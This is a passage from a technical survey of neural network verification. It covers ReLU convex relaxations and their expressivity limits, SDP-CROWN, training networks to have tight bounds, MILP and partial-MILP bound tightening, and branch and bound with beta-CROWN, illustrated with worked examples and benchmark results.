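There can be exponentially many of these inequalities, but a tool doesn't need to list them. For a given point, it can sort the inputs by how far they are from p as a fraction of their interval, and add them to I in that order until the next one would make ℓ(I) negative. That input is h, and the resulting inequality is the tightest at that point. The gain over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In experiments, a fast algorithm that used these inequalities outperformed the best possible method based on triangles.

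Multi-neuron relaxations instead consider several ReLUs in a layer together. One of the first, k-ReLU, jointly constrains the inputs and outputs of up to k unstable neurons. In the example, the convex hull for both first-layer ReLUs also gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, provided it is computed using the constraint |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Bounds of [−2, 2] on each pre-activation alone would allow z1 = z2 = 2, and the joint hull would be no tighter than two separate triangles.

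Both approaches add cutting planes, which are inequalities that the real network always satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. Verifiers such as GCP-CROWN use cutting planes to tighten CROWN-style bounds, mostly within branch and bound.

### What the theorems rule out

Changing the network's weights while keeping the function it computes can make triangle bounds tighter, but for some functions no choice of weights makes them exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved this for the maximum of two numbers. One network that computes it is:

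max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

When both inputs lie in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1.

The proof covers every finite ReLU network that computes this function. Such a network divides the input plane into finitely many regions in which it is linear. So some point on the line x = y has a small neighborhood in which each ReLU either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch at all. In that neighborhood, a network with a single ReLU can replace the original without loosening the triangle bounds. After shifting and scaling, this simpler network has the same error as the one above.

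The theorem rules out only bounds that are exact on all input boxes at once, so a network could still have exact bounds on some boxes, or close approximations to them. Earlier work showed that for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates it and has even interval bounds as accurate as desired, although the network may have to be extremely wide. For every convex piecewise linear function of one input, the triangle relaxation can give exact bounds if the network is chosen suitably.

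The maximum of several inputs is convex, piecewise linear and monotone (it never decreases when an input grows), so the theorem implies that triangle bounds cannot be exact for all functions with these properties. Yet if a function is known to be monotone, evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range over that box.

The inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y is enough to give the exact upper bound here. The theorem still holds, because by "single-neuron" it means a relaxation that uses only the difference x − y, while this inequality uses x and y separately. k-ReLU gives an upper bound of 1.5 for any k, since there is only one unstable neuron.

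Multi-neuron relaxations have limits too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied an idealized method that computes the convex hull of each whole layer, with all its neurons together. This gives exact bounds after one layer of ReLUs, but not for deeper networks in general. Their counterexample starts from the square [−1, 1]² and computes:

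u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5),  u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The network can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1). The next layer computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but has a minimum of 1 over the points the network can produce. Layer-wise hulls therefore give a lower bound no higher than 0. Multiplying the output by a constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

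Mao and colleagues extended this to relaxations that process several layers at once. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, there is a network for which the bounds aren't exact. They also proved that for any ReLU network and any convex polytope of inputs, another network computes the same function on those inputs and has exact layer-wise hull bounds. Constructing that network requires already knowing the exact bounds, so this isn't a practical algorithm. Layer-wise hulls also become exact after splitting the input set into pieces whose images stay convex at every layer. In the worst case this never needs more pieces than splitting until every neuron is stable, and it sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

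### When the inputs form a ball

When the input set is a Euclidean ball, CROWN optimizes its final linear function exactly over the ball, but the lines it uses for the ReLUs don't account for the ball's shape.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how loose CROWN bounds can be with the function −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on a disc of radius 1 around zero. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so CROWN gives the lower bound −(x1 + x2)/2 − 1. This bound has to hold on the whole square around the disc, including the corner (1, 1), which is outside the disc. On the disc alone, the constant can be −0.707 instead of −1. Minimizing over the disc then gives −1.41, the function's exact minimum there, while CROWN's bound gives −1.71.

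SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's slopes and improves the constant. For a ball of radius ρ centered at zero, a weighted sum of ReLUs with weights c and any slopes g satisfies:

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖2

The minimum applies to each coordinate separately. CROWN's constant has the same form but uses the 1-norm, which is up to √n times as large as the 2-norm for n coordinates. If the example had 784 ReLUs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, CROWN's lower bound would be −406 and the exact minimum would be −28.

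The formula comes from semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices that can represent how neurons vary together. Solving these programs directly takes time that grows with the cube of the network's size. Chiu and colleagues simplified the dual problem by hand to leave only one extra parameter per layer, which a tool can tune along with the slopes. They proved that the improved constant is the best possible for a single ReLU layer and a ball centered at zero. For deeper networks and other centers, the evidence that it helps comes from experiments.

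They tested it on 200 images per network. The percentages below are the shares of images verified, except in the last column, where an attack gives an upper limit on what any verifier could achieve:

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | Triangles, all LPs | Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 1.5% | 9% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0% | 10% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
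| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0% | too slow | 77% | 79.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5% | too slow | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

On MNIST ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN took 88 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 66. SDP-CROWN is α-CROWN with constants that account for the ball, so this change explains the 79.5-point difference between them. The other 4.5 points up to the limit may come from remaining looseness or from counterexamples that the attack missed.

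Most of the looseness on ConvSmall seems to come from relaxing each ReLU over its own interval, and probably not from putting a box around the input. The all-LP method used the exact ball as its input set, yet it verified only 10% of images, while SDP-CROWN verified 81.5%. The LPs were too slow to run on ConvLarge, so no experiment separates the two effects there.

The networks also favored methods suited to balls, because Chiu and colleagues had trained them to have a small Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. On MNIST ConvLarge, a simple bound that multiplies one such limit per layer verified 77% of images in about a second in total. SDP-CROWN's advantage over that bound was much larger on CIFAR-10, at 16 percentage points. On the small MLP, a full semidefinite relaxation verified 53% of images, far more than SDP-CROWN, but took about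 0.3 hours per image.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

Training can affect tightness more than the choice of bounding method. The 2019 results above include two networks with the same architecture, both evaluated at radius 0.1. The all-LP upper bound on the error is 61.59% for the network trained against attacks and 17.24% for the one trained for verification. The second bound is less than 3 percentage points above the true error.

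Training for verification minimizes an upper bound, computed from a relaxation, on the network's worst-case loss. This produces weights that make the relaxation tight, which tends to leave fewer neurons unstable, as in the two MNIST classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared. Training for a large radius also lowers accuracy. In Salman and colleagues' tests, error on unperturbed images was 4.09% after training for a radius of 0.1 and 39.22% after training for 0.3.

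Baader and colleagues note that training with interval arithmetic consistently gives better results than training with tighter relaxations, apparently because the tighter ones are harder to optimize.

Tsay adapted the idea to networks that stand in for a complicated function inside a larger optimization problem. The training loss includes penalties for features that slow a mixed-integer solver:

- The bound-width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons.
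- The stability penalty averages the smaller of |l| and u over the hidden neurons, counting stable ones as zero. It pushes each unstable neuron toward the nearer way of becoming stable.
- The LP-gap penalty fixes a training input and measures how far the LP relaxation's output can be from the network's real output.

The last penalty can be positive even though the input is fixed. At the input (0, 0) in the example network, z1 and z2 are both 0, but each triangle allows a post-activation of up to 1. The LP therefore allows v = −0.5, while the network outputs −2.5, a gap of 2. An LP solver's dual variables provide the gradient of this gap, so training doesn't have to differentiate through the solver.

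These penalties reduced mixed-integer solving times by up to four orders of magnitude and kept accuracy competitive. Tsay used interval arithmetic for the bounds and tested regression networks, so it is unclear how much the penalties would tighten CROWN bounds on image classifiers.

Fingerhut and colleagues went further and changed the architecture. Their network is the difference of two subnetworks, P(x) − N(x), whose nonnegative weights ensure that neither output falls when an input rises. For inputs between x̲ and x̄, the output lies in:

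[P(x̲) − N(x̄), P(x̄) − N(x̲)]

Computing this interval takes two ordinary runs of the network. Its width depends on how training divides the function between P and N. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| ranges over [0, 1] when x is between 0 and 2. With P = x and N = 2max(x − 1, 0), the interval is [−2, 2]. With P = min(x, 1) and N = max(x − 1, 0), it is [−1, 1]. No split can give a width below 2 here, because the width is at least the function's total rise plus its total fall, and each is 1.

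Adding the interval's width to the training loss encourages a good split. On a model of connected water tanks, a small width penalty reduced the interval's width from 1.88 to 1.00 times the sampled range, while R² fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. On the eight-layer, one-input networks described earlier, the two-run interval was narrower than CROWN's and 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's. It was 256 times faster to compute than CROWN's and 20,600 times faster than α-CROWN's. All of these tests used regression tasks, and the method only works for networks designed this way from the start.

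## When tighter bounds repay their cost

A verifier that tightens its bounds spends time before the main search in the hope of saving more time during it. If computing the bounds takes time B, each later solve takes time S, and k solves share the same bounds, the total time is:

B + kS

A tighter method takes longer to compute bounds but usually shortens each solve. It saves time overall only if the extra bounding time is less than the total time saved across all the solves that use those bounds. For example, bounds that take an extra 60 seconds and save 5 seconds per solve reduce the total time once more than 12 solves share them. Tighter bounds can also be useful when they don't save time, because they may let the verifier settle a problem that would otherwise hit the time limit.

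### The ladder of methods

Optimization-based bound tightening means solving an optimization problem for each neuron's minimum and another for its maximum. The problems can be LPs, full MILPs or something in between. Together with the two methods that need no solver, they form a ladder. In the table, U is the number of unstable neurons in the earlier layers and K is a number that the user chooses:

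| Method | Work for one bound on one neuron | Upper bound on v in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | One pass over the incoming weights | 1.5 |
| CROWN | One substitution back to the input | 0.5 |
| LP relaxation | One linear program | 0.5 |
| Partial MILP | Up to 2^K linear programs | 0.5 with K = 1 |
| Full MILP | Up to 2^U linear programs | −0.5 |

A method that takes more computation doesn't always give a tighter bound. In the example, the three middle methods all give 0.5, so switching from CROWN to an LP wouldn't tighten the bound.

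Bounding neurons with LPs is much slower than with CROWN because a GPU can bound a whole layer at once with CROWN, while a solver has to handle each LP separately. Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that solving two LPs per neuron scales badly to deep and large networks. The CIFAR-10 classifier discussed earlier would need nearly 60,000 LPs for every image, the same as the number of MILPs.

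### Tightening only the unstable neurons

Once the bounds show that a ReLU is stable, tightening them further can't improve its encoding. Tjeng and colleagues use this fact in a rule they call progressive bounds tightening:

1. Bound the neuron with the fastest method.
2. If the bounds show that it is stable, stop.
3. Otherwise, apply the next method and keep the tighter limit on each side.

If the neuron is still unstable after the last method, it gets a binary variable, and the tightest bounds found become the constants in its encoding.

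In the example network, interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds on z1 and z2, so a tool doesn't need to tighten them. For v, it would try successively tighter methods up to the full MILP, the only one that gives an upper bound below zero. Once it has that bound, the tool can stop without tightening the lower bound.

When Tjeng and colleagues tested the rule in 2017, they used only interval arithmetic and LPs. On the MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that was trained for provable robustness, computing the bounds took an average of 3.44 seconds per image and the main solve took 0.08. When they ran LPs without trying interval arithmetic first, the bounds took 7.66 seconds and the main solve 0.11. The solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes in both cases, so the additional LPs did not shorten the search.

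Even with the rule, bounding took 98% of the total time. A faster way to bound neurons would therefore have helped far more than a faster search. Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding methods between interval arithmetic and LPs, and CROWN is now one such method.

Another of their tests shows a drawback of sharing bounds between solves. Computing bounds that hold for every valid image took 3,593 seconds, and they then reused these bounds for each test image. This reduced the remaining bounding time to 1.49 seconds per image, but the main solve rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds and the average search grew from about 2 nodes to 650. Bounds that cover all images leave more neurons unstable, so reusing them increases k in the formula above but can also increase S.

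### Exact bounds compared with LP bounds

Badilla and colleagues tested whether exact bounds are worth computing when LP bounds are available. They trained 96 fully connected MNIST classifiers, covering four architectures, two types of regularization at three strengths each, and four levels of pruning. Regularization penalizes large weights during training, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero afterwards.

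For each network they computed exact bounds with MILPs, looser bounds with LPs, and "naive" bounds that need no solver. The solver had up to an hour for each bound. If a MILP did not finish, they used its dual bound.

The naive method gives every neuron in a layer the same limit on its absolute value. This limit is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron in the layer, times the largest upper bound in the previous layer, plus the largest absolute bias. In the example network, this gives 2 × 2 + 2.5 = 6.5, so v lies in [−6.5, 6.5]. Interval arithmetic gives the much tighter [−2.5, 1.5].

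The LP bounds were close to the exact ones. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice as large as the exact one. But the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer, so LP bounds may be much looser on deeper networks. The comparison may also slightly understate the gap, since some of the "exact" bounds could be dual bounds from programs that were not solved to optimality.

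LP bounds took much less time to compute than exact MILP bounds. Pruning and stronger regularization shortened the MILP runs more than the LP runs, so the time needed to compute exact bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained and pruned.

Badilla and colleagues then tested the bounds in a verification problem, using one network of each architecture and ten images, one for each digit. They looked for the perturbation of up to 0.18 per pixel that did most to change the label, and gave the solver an hour for each problem. They excluded the time spent computing the bounds, so the results measure only the bounds' effect on the main solve.

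The solver found and proved the optimum most often with exact bounds, followed by LP bounds and then naive bounds. But LP bounds did better overall when the count also included problems in which the solver came within 1% of the optimum. A verifier can often stop within that margin, because it only needs to know whether the maximum is above or below a threshold.

The results depended on the architecture:

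- On the shallower networks, the solver came within 1% with all three kinds of bounds, so even naive bounds were good enough.
- On networks with two hidden layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds did better than exact ones.
- On the deepest networks, exact bounds did best.

Tighter bounds can't weaken the LP relaxation, but they can still slow the solver by sending it down a different search path. With only ten problems per setting, the lead of the LP bounds over exact bounds on the wide networks could easily be due to chance. Still, exact bounds gave no clear advantage there, even though the test didn't count the time needed to compute them. They did help on the deepest networks, but the experiment doesn't show whether they saved more time than they took to compute.

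Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers. This would use the exact MILPs where LP bounds are loosest, but the MILPs for those layers also have the most binary variables.

### LP tightening on small networks

In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue more firmly against exact bounds, saying that the time spent on the MILPs quickly outweighs the time saved later. They did not test this and used only LPs in their experiments.

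Those experiments covered 1,080 small networks, each trained to approximate one of three functions of two variables. The networks had between one and ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and the task was to find the input that minimizes the output. Compared with interval arithmetic, LP tightening had these average effects:

- It reduced the distance between lower and upper bounds to 0.54 of its original value.
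- It raised the percentage of stable neurons by 5.5.
- It reduced solving time to 0.57 of its original value, among problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds.

Tightening the bounds nearly halved the time for problems that were already manageable, but it allowed few additional problems to be solved within the 300-second limit.

Bounds can become narrower without making the relaxation stronger. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. Bounds of [−2, 2] on that neuron become [−0.2, 0.2], but its triangle only changes scale, so the relaxation allows the same outputs. Plate and colleagues rescaled a ten-layer network this way, with factors chosen to make the weights small. The hidden-layer bounds became about as narrow as those from LPs, but the output bounds did not change. Comparing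 methods by average bound width is therefore fair only when they bound the same network with the same weights.

Pruning, by contrast, can make the relaxation stronger. Lastrucci and colleagues prove that setting weights to zero never widens the bounds from interval arithmetic if the other weights stay fixed. In tests on more than 1,000 networks, pruning made optimization between ten and ten thousand times faster, both because the bounds were tighter and because the problems were smaller. The pruned network computes a different function, though, so a proof about it does not cover the original. Pruning is useful when the user can still choose which network to deploy.

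### Using CROWN bounds in a MILP

A tool can also compute all the bounds with CROWN and use the MILP solver only for the final problem, which avoids solving a separate program for each hidden neuron. α,β-CROWN does this when it combines α-CROWN bounds with a MILP, a method Ladner and colleagues call α-CROWN + MIP.

In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) measured how CROWN bounds affect a MILP in control problems. Their tool encodes a neural controller and an approximation of the system's motion, then solves MILPs to find the states the system can reach. It originally took its bounds from MaxSens, which works forward through the layers. They replaced MaxSens with CROWN and reran two benchmarks.

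The first system was TORA, a model of a cart with an actuator, whose controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. CROWN reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 126 to 53 and the running time by 13%. The volume of the reachable set was 0.6656 with both methods, as expected when the ReLU encoding is exact.

The time saved is small considering that CROWN removed 58% of the binary variables. The solver might have settled most of those variables quickly anyway. It also has to handle the binary variables that describe the cart's motion, which CROWN doesn't affect.

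The second benchmark was a car model whose controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Five ReLUs were unstable with either method, and the running time hardly changed. With one hidden layer and a box of inputs, CROWN cannot tighten the bounds on the ReLUs' inputs, because interval arithmetic already computes them exactly.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried adding 100 of the inequalities that use a neuron's separate inputs, which can be tighter than the triangle relaxation. On TORA, this cut the time from 520 to 305 seconds, a larger saving than CROWN gave. On the car model, CROWN and the extra inequalities together raised the time from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds. Extra constraints tighten the relaxation but make every LP in the search larger.

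### Partial MILP

A full MILP uses a binary variable for every unstable ReLU in the earlier layers, although many of them have little effect on the neuron being bounded. Partial MILP uses binary variables only for the K unstable ReLUs that affect that neuron most, and the triangle relaxation for the rest. The results are LP bounds when K = 0 and exact bounds when every unstable ReLU has a binary variable.

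*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) applies this one layer at a time. For each neuron in a layer, the tool chooses K earlier ReLUs, minimizes and maximizes the neuron's pre-activation, and uses the results as bounds when it moves on to the next layer.

Zhang and Xu apply the binary limit described earlier by selecting one list of ReLUs for the whole encoding. Partial MILP makes a new selection for every neuron, so it can use many different binary variables over a run while keeping each program small.

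Each program requires at most 2^K linear programs, one for each combination of its binary variables. With two programs per neuron, a network of N neurons needs at most:

2N × 2^K linear programs

The maximum number of linear programs grows exponentially with K but, for a fixed K, only in proportion to N. For 500 neurons and K = 20, it is about a billion. In the worst case, branch and bound on the same network examines 2^500 combinations for each output, a number with 151 digits. Both methods usually need far less computation than in their worst case, so only experiments can show which is faster.

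In the example network, K = 1 isn't enough to prove the property. As in the earlier test of binary limits, one binary variable in the first layer still allows a1 + a2 = 3, while two lower the maximum to 2. The tool then uses this maximum to bound v, which proves the property.

### Choosing which ReLUs get binary variables

Partial MILP works well only if it picks the right ReLUs. Liao and colleagues choose them with a single LP. To find an upper bound on a target neuron, the tool relaxes every unstable ReLU and maximizes the target. The solution gives each earlier ReLU an input z and an output a, which may be higher than ReLU(z) under the triangle relaxation.

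If a ReLU is in the layer just before the target and its weight into the target is w, its score is:

w(a − ReLU(z))

The score is how much the target would fall if we corrected that ReLU's output and changed nothing else. When w is negative, the LP has already made a as small as possible, so a = ReLU(z) and the score is zero.

For a ReLU one layer further back, the tool corrects the ReLU's output and computes how much each pre-activation in the next layer changes. It then carries these changes through that layer's ReLUs, using the triangle's upper line where the weight into the target is positive and the ReLU function itself where the weight is negative. The score is the resulting drop in the target.

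Liao and colleagues prove that giving one ReLU a binary variable never lowers the bound by more than that ReLU's score. The corrected values satisfy all the constraints of the new program, in which that ReLU is exact, so the new maximum is at least the corrected value of the target. A ReLU with a score of zero therefore can't improve the bound on its own.

Giving a binary variable to a ReLU with a score of 0 may still help if another ReLU gets one too, as the example network shows. One solution of the LP is the input (1, 1), with a1 = 2 and a2 = 1. The first output is correct, since z1 = 2, but the second should be 0, so the scores are 0 and 1. If the tool gives a binary variable only to the second ReLU, the solver can move to the input (1, −1), where a2 = 2 is correct and the first ReLU's triangle allows a1 = 1, so the maximum is still 3.

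A tool that discarded every ReLU with a zero score would never get below 3 here. Liao and colleagues' tool avoids this when the minimum number of binary variables is large enough, because it takes that many ReLUs from the top of the ranking, whatever their scores. It applies a score threshold only to the next three.

The new score was compared with two others on a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, using the average width of the bounds in the fourth layer for one image. An older rule by Huang and colleagues multiplies the width of a neuron's interval by the absolute value of its weight into the target. This rule needed 24 binary variables to match what the new score achieved with 4. It uses only the layer just before the target, and it can give a high score to a ReLU with a negative weight that has no effect on the upper bound.

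A third score, adapted from the rules branch-and-bound verifiers use to choose splits, needed 22 binary variables to match 10. It estimates the largest error each triangle could cause, regardless of where the LP's solution lies. But even a wide triangle causes no error if the solution is at one of its corners, where the relaxation is exact.

### How much each binary variable helps

Liao and colleagues measured width and time for the third layer of an MNIST network called 5×100, which has 500 ReLUs. These are the results for one image:

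| Binary variables per program | Average width of the bounds | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 |
| 25 | 1.06 | 139.9 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373.1 |
| 116 (maximum) | 0.90 | 3,300 |

The first 20 binary variables removed 71% of the width that all 116 removed, in about 1% of the time. The next nine took another 331 seconds and reduced the width by only 0.14. With up to about 20 binary variables, the solver seems able to rule out most combinations without checking them, but the time rises steeply beyond 25.

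Giving every unstable ReLU a binary variable and stopping the solver early also saves time, but this worked less well. At a later layer, partial MILP with six binary variables reached an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while the full MILP took 407 seconds to reach the same width using the same bounds on the earlier layers. A solver that handles every ReLU can spend much of its time on ones that barely affect the answer.

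Accurate bounds on early layers are especially valuable. When Liao and colleagues used plain LPs for the second layer of 5×100, the third-layer bounds were much wider than when they used partial MILP for both layers. Their tool therefore uses the most binary variables near the input. In the fully connected networks, each program has at least 48 for the second layer, 21 for the third, 11 for the fourth and 6 for the fifth. The minimum rises to 14 for the output layer, which has few neurons and decides the result.

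Badilla and colleagues suggest putting the effort where LP bounds are loosest, whereas Liao and colleagues try to stop the error before it builds up. The second approach has experimental support and the advantage that programs for early layers are smaller. Badilla and colleagues did not test their plan.

### Hybrid MILP and Refined β-CROWN

Partial MILP takes too long to be worth using on easy images. Liao and colleagues therefore built a verifier, Hybrid MILP, that first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on larger networks. It then uses partial MILP only on images for which α,β-CROWN found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

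They compared it with α,β-CROWN alone and with Refined β-CROWN, which uses full MILPs to compute very accurate bounds for the first few layers and then runs branch and bound. The table gives the share of the first 100 test images that each method left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. In the names of the MNIST networks, 5×100 means five layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
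| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | did not scale | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | did not scale | 11% (417 s) |

On 5×100, raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds reduced the undecided share only from 57% to 50%. Hybrid MILP started from the same 10-second run and reduced the undecided share to 13%. A single MILP for the whole problem, with a 10,000-second limit, verified 40% of the images, the same share as α,β-CROWN with its 2,000-second limit. Hybrid MILP's improvement therefore came from tightening the hidden-layer bounds, since neither a longer search nor a full exact encoding achieved a similar reduction.

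Refined β-CROWN also shows how much accurate early bounds can help. It matched Hybrid MILP on 5×100 and left only one more image undecided on 5×200. On the eight-layer networks, it had time to run full MILPs for only some neurons and fell further behind Hybrid MILP. It could not handle the two largest hard networks, which have 3,000 and 16,634 ReLUs.

The gain was smaller on CNN-B-Adv. Hybrid MILP left nine fewer images undecided than α,β-CROWN but took slightly longer on average. The times are hard to compare directly because partial MILP ran on 20 CPU threads and α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU.

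The number of ReLUs did not reliably predict which networks needed this treatment. Liao and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs that was trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN took two seconds per image and left no images undecided, so partial MILP was not needed. However, the network classified only 29% of the images correctly.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

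Badilla and colleagues found LP bounds good enough in most cases, and Plate and colleagues dismissed MILP tightening as too computationally demanding. Yet Liao and colleagues completed verification for dozens more images by adding binary variables. These results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways.

The studies used different networks. Badilla and colleagues regularized and pruned theirs, and the LP bounds were at most twice as large as the exact ones, even after ten layers. On 5×100, which was not trained for verification, the average LP width was already about twice the full-MILP width at the third layer. Plate and colleagues' networks had only two inputs and at most 500 hidden neurons, and the solver often finished quickly whichever bounds it was given. Exact bounds help more when LP bounds are loose and the main solve is hard.

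The perturbation sizes also differed. Badilla and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.18. At that radius, most images probably have a counterexample on a network without robust training, so no bounds could prove them robust. Liao and colleagues used radii between 0.015 and 0.035 on MNIST, and attacks failed on 86% to 96% of the images. Many of those images may be robust, and whether a verifier can prove it depends on how tight the bounds are.

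Tightening also takes longer at a larger radius. For one image on 6×500, the average time per partial MILP rose from 1.4 seconds at a radius of 0.035 to 44.6 seconds at 0.1. The extra time was worthwhile here because partial MILP verified the image at 0.1, close to the radius of about 0.11 at which a counterexample exists, while α,β-CROWN could not verify it beyond 0.047 in 10,000 seconds.

Finally, the studies treated the time spent computing bounds differently. Badilla and colleagues left it out because the time per solve depends on how many solves share the bounds. Plate and colleagues minimized each network's output once, so the bounds had to save at least as much time in a single solve as they took to compute. Liao and colleagues included the bounding time and computed new bounds for every image, but they used them only on images that a fast verifier had already failed to settle. Without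 these bounds, another half hour of search usually gave no answer for those images.

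## Getting a complete answer from loose bounds by branching

A verifier can reach an exact verdict without exact hulls by using branch and bound. If its bounds are too loose to prove the property for all inputs at once, it divides the problem into cases, bounds each case separately, and keeps dividing the ones it has not yet proved. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, built a family of such verifiers from the mixed-integer formulation and showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of branch and bound.

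### Splitting ReLUs

Splitting an unstable ReLU gives one case with z ≥ 0, where a = z, and another with z ≤ 0, where a = 0. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so the tool no longer needs a triangle for it. The full procedure is:

1. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bound is below the threshold, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, pick an unproved case and split one of its unstable ReLUs.
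3. Bound the output in both new cases. Discard a case if its bound is below the threshold or if no input belongs to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cases remain, which proves the property, or until the tool finds a counterexample.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes BaBSR, a verifier that solves a linear program in each case and always continues with the case that has the worst bound. It looks for counterexamples by running the real network on the input that the linear program returns.

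The choice of which ReLU to split affects how many cases the search needs. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, computes actual bounds for the few most promising splits before choosing. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) switched from BaBSR's rule to this one on a CIFAR-10 network, and the average number of cases fell from about 510,000 to 208,000.

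A tool can also split the input box. Smaller boxes make all the bounds tighter, so this works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each one would create 2^784 boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only ReLU splits.

### The example in three cases

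In the example network, CROWN's bound at the root (the problem before any splits) is v ≤ 0.5, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.1. The tool splits z1 first and then, where necessary, z2:

| Case | Upper bound on a1 + a2 | Maximum over the square | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | x1 + 2 | 3 | Split z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | Split z2 |
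| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 | Proved |

Every input in the square belongs to at least one of the three proved cases. In each case, a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so v ≤ −0.5 and y = 0. The last ReLU needs no split because the new bounds show it is always off.

### β-CROWN

The tool maximized each bound in this table over the whole square, including inputs outside the case. That was good enough here, but it can fail even after every ReLU has been split.

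Suppose the property were x1 − a1 − a2 ≤ 0.1, with the same first layer. It is true because the expression never exceeds 0. In the case z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the expression is x1. Its maximum over the square is 1, so the property remains unproved, and no ReLUs are left to split. All inputs in this case have x1 ≤ 0, but plain CROWN cannot use that fact.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. When it computes an upper bound and the backward substitution reaches a split neuron, it adds βz if the case requires z ≥ 0, or subtracts βz if the case requires z ≤ 0. The added amount is never negative for an input in the case, so the upper bound stays valid there. In the example just given, the bound becomes:

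x1 ≤ x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 1/2, everything on the right cancels and the bound is 0, which proves the property in this case.

Wang and colleagues state the general result for lower bounds, where the signs of the added terms are reversed. For a box C and a set of split constraints Z:

min f(x) over x ∈ C with z ∈ Z  ≥  max over β ≥ 0 of min over x ∈ C of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c

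The vector a and the constant c come from ordinary CROWN, with the exact line in place of the relaxation at each split neuron. P and q describe how the multiplier terms change the coefficients and the constant after substitution. If the box has center x0 and each input can move by ε, the inner minimum is:

(a + Pβ)·x0 + q·β + c − ε‖a + Pβ‖1

Setting every β to 0 gives back CROWN's bound. Any nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the tool can tune β and the slopes α together by gradient steps and stop at any point. With the hidden-layer bounds fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as an LP relaxation that includes the split constraints.

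### Why branching is complete

The search is finite because a network with U unstable neurons allows at most U splits along any branch, which gives at most 2^U cases in which every neuron is fixed. It remains to show that the tool can settle each of these cases.

Once every ReLU is fixed as a = z or a = 0, each pre-activation and the output are linear functions of the input. The split constraints are therefore linear too, and the case contains the inputs in the box that satisfy them. Finding the largest output over these inputs is a linear program with no binary variables.

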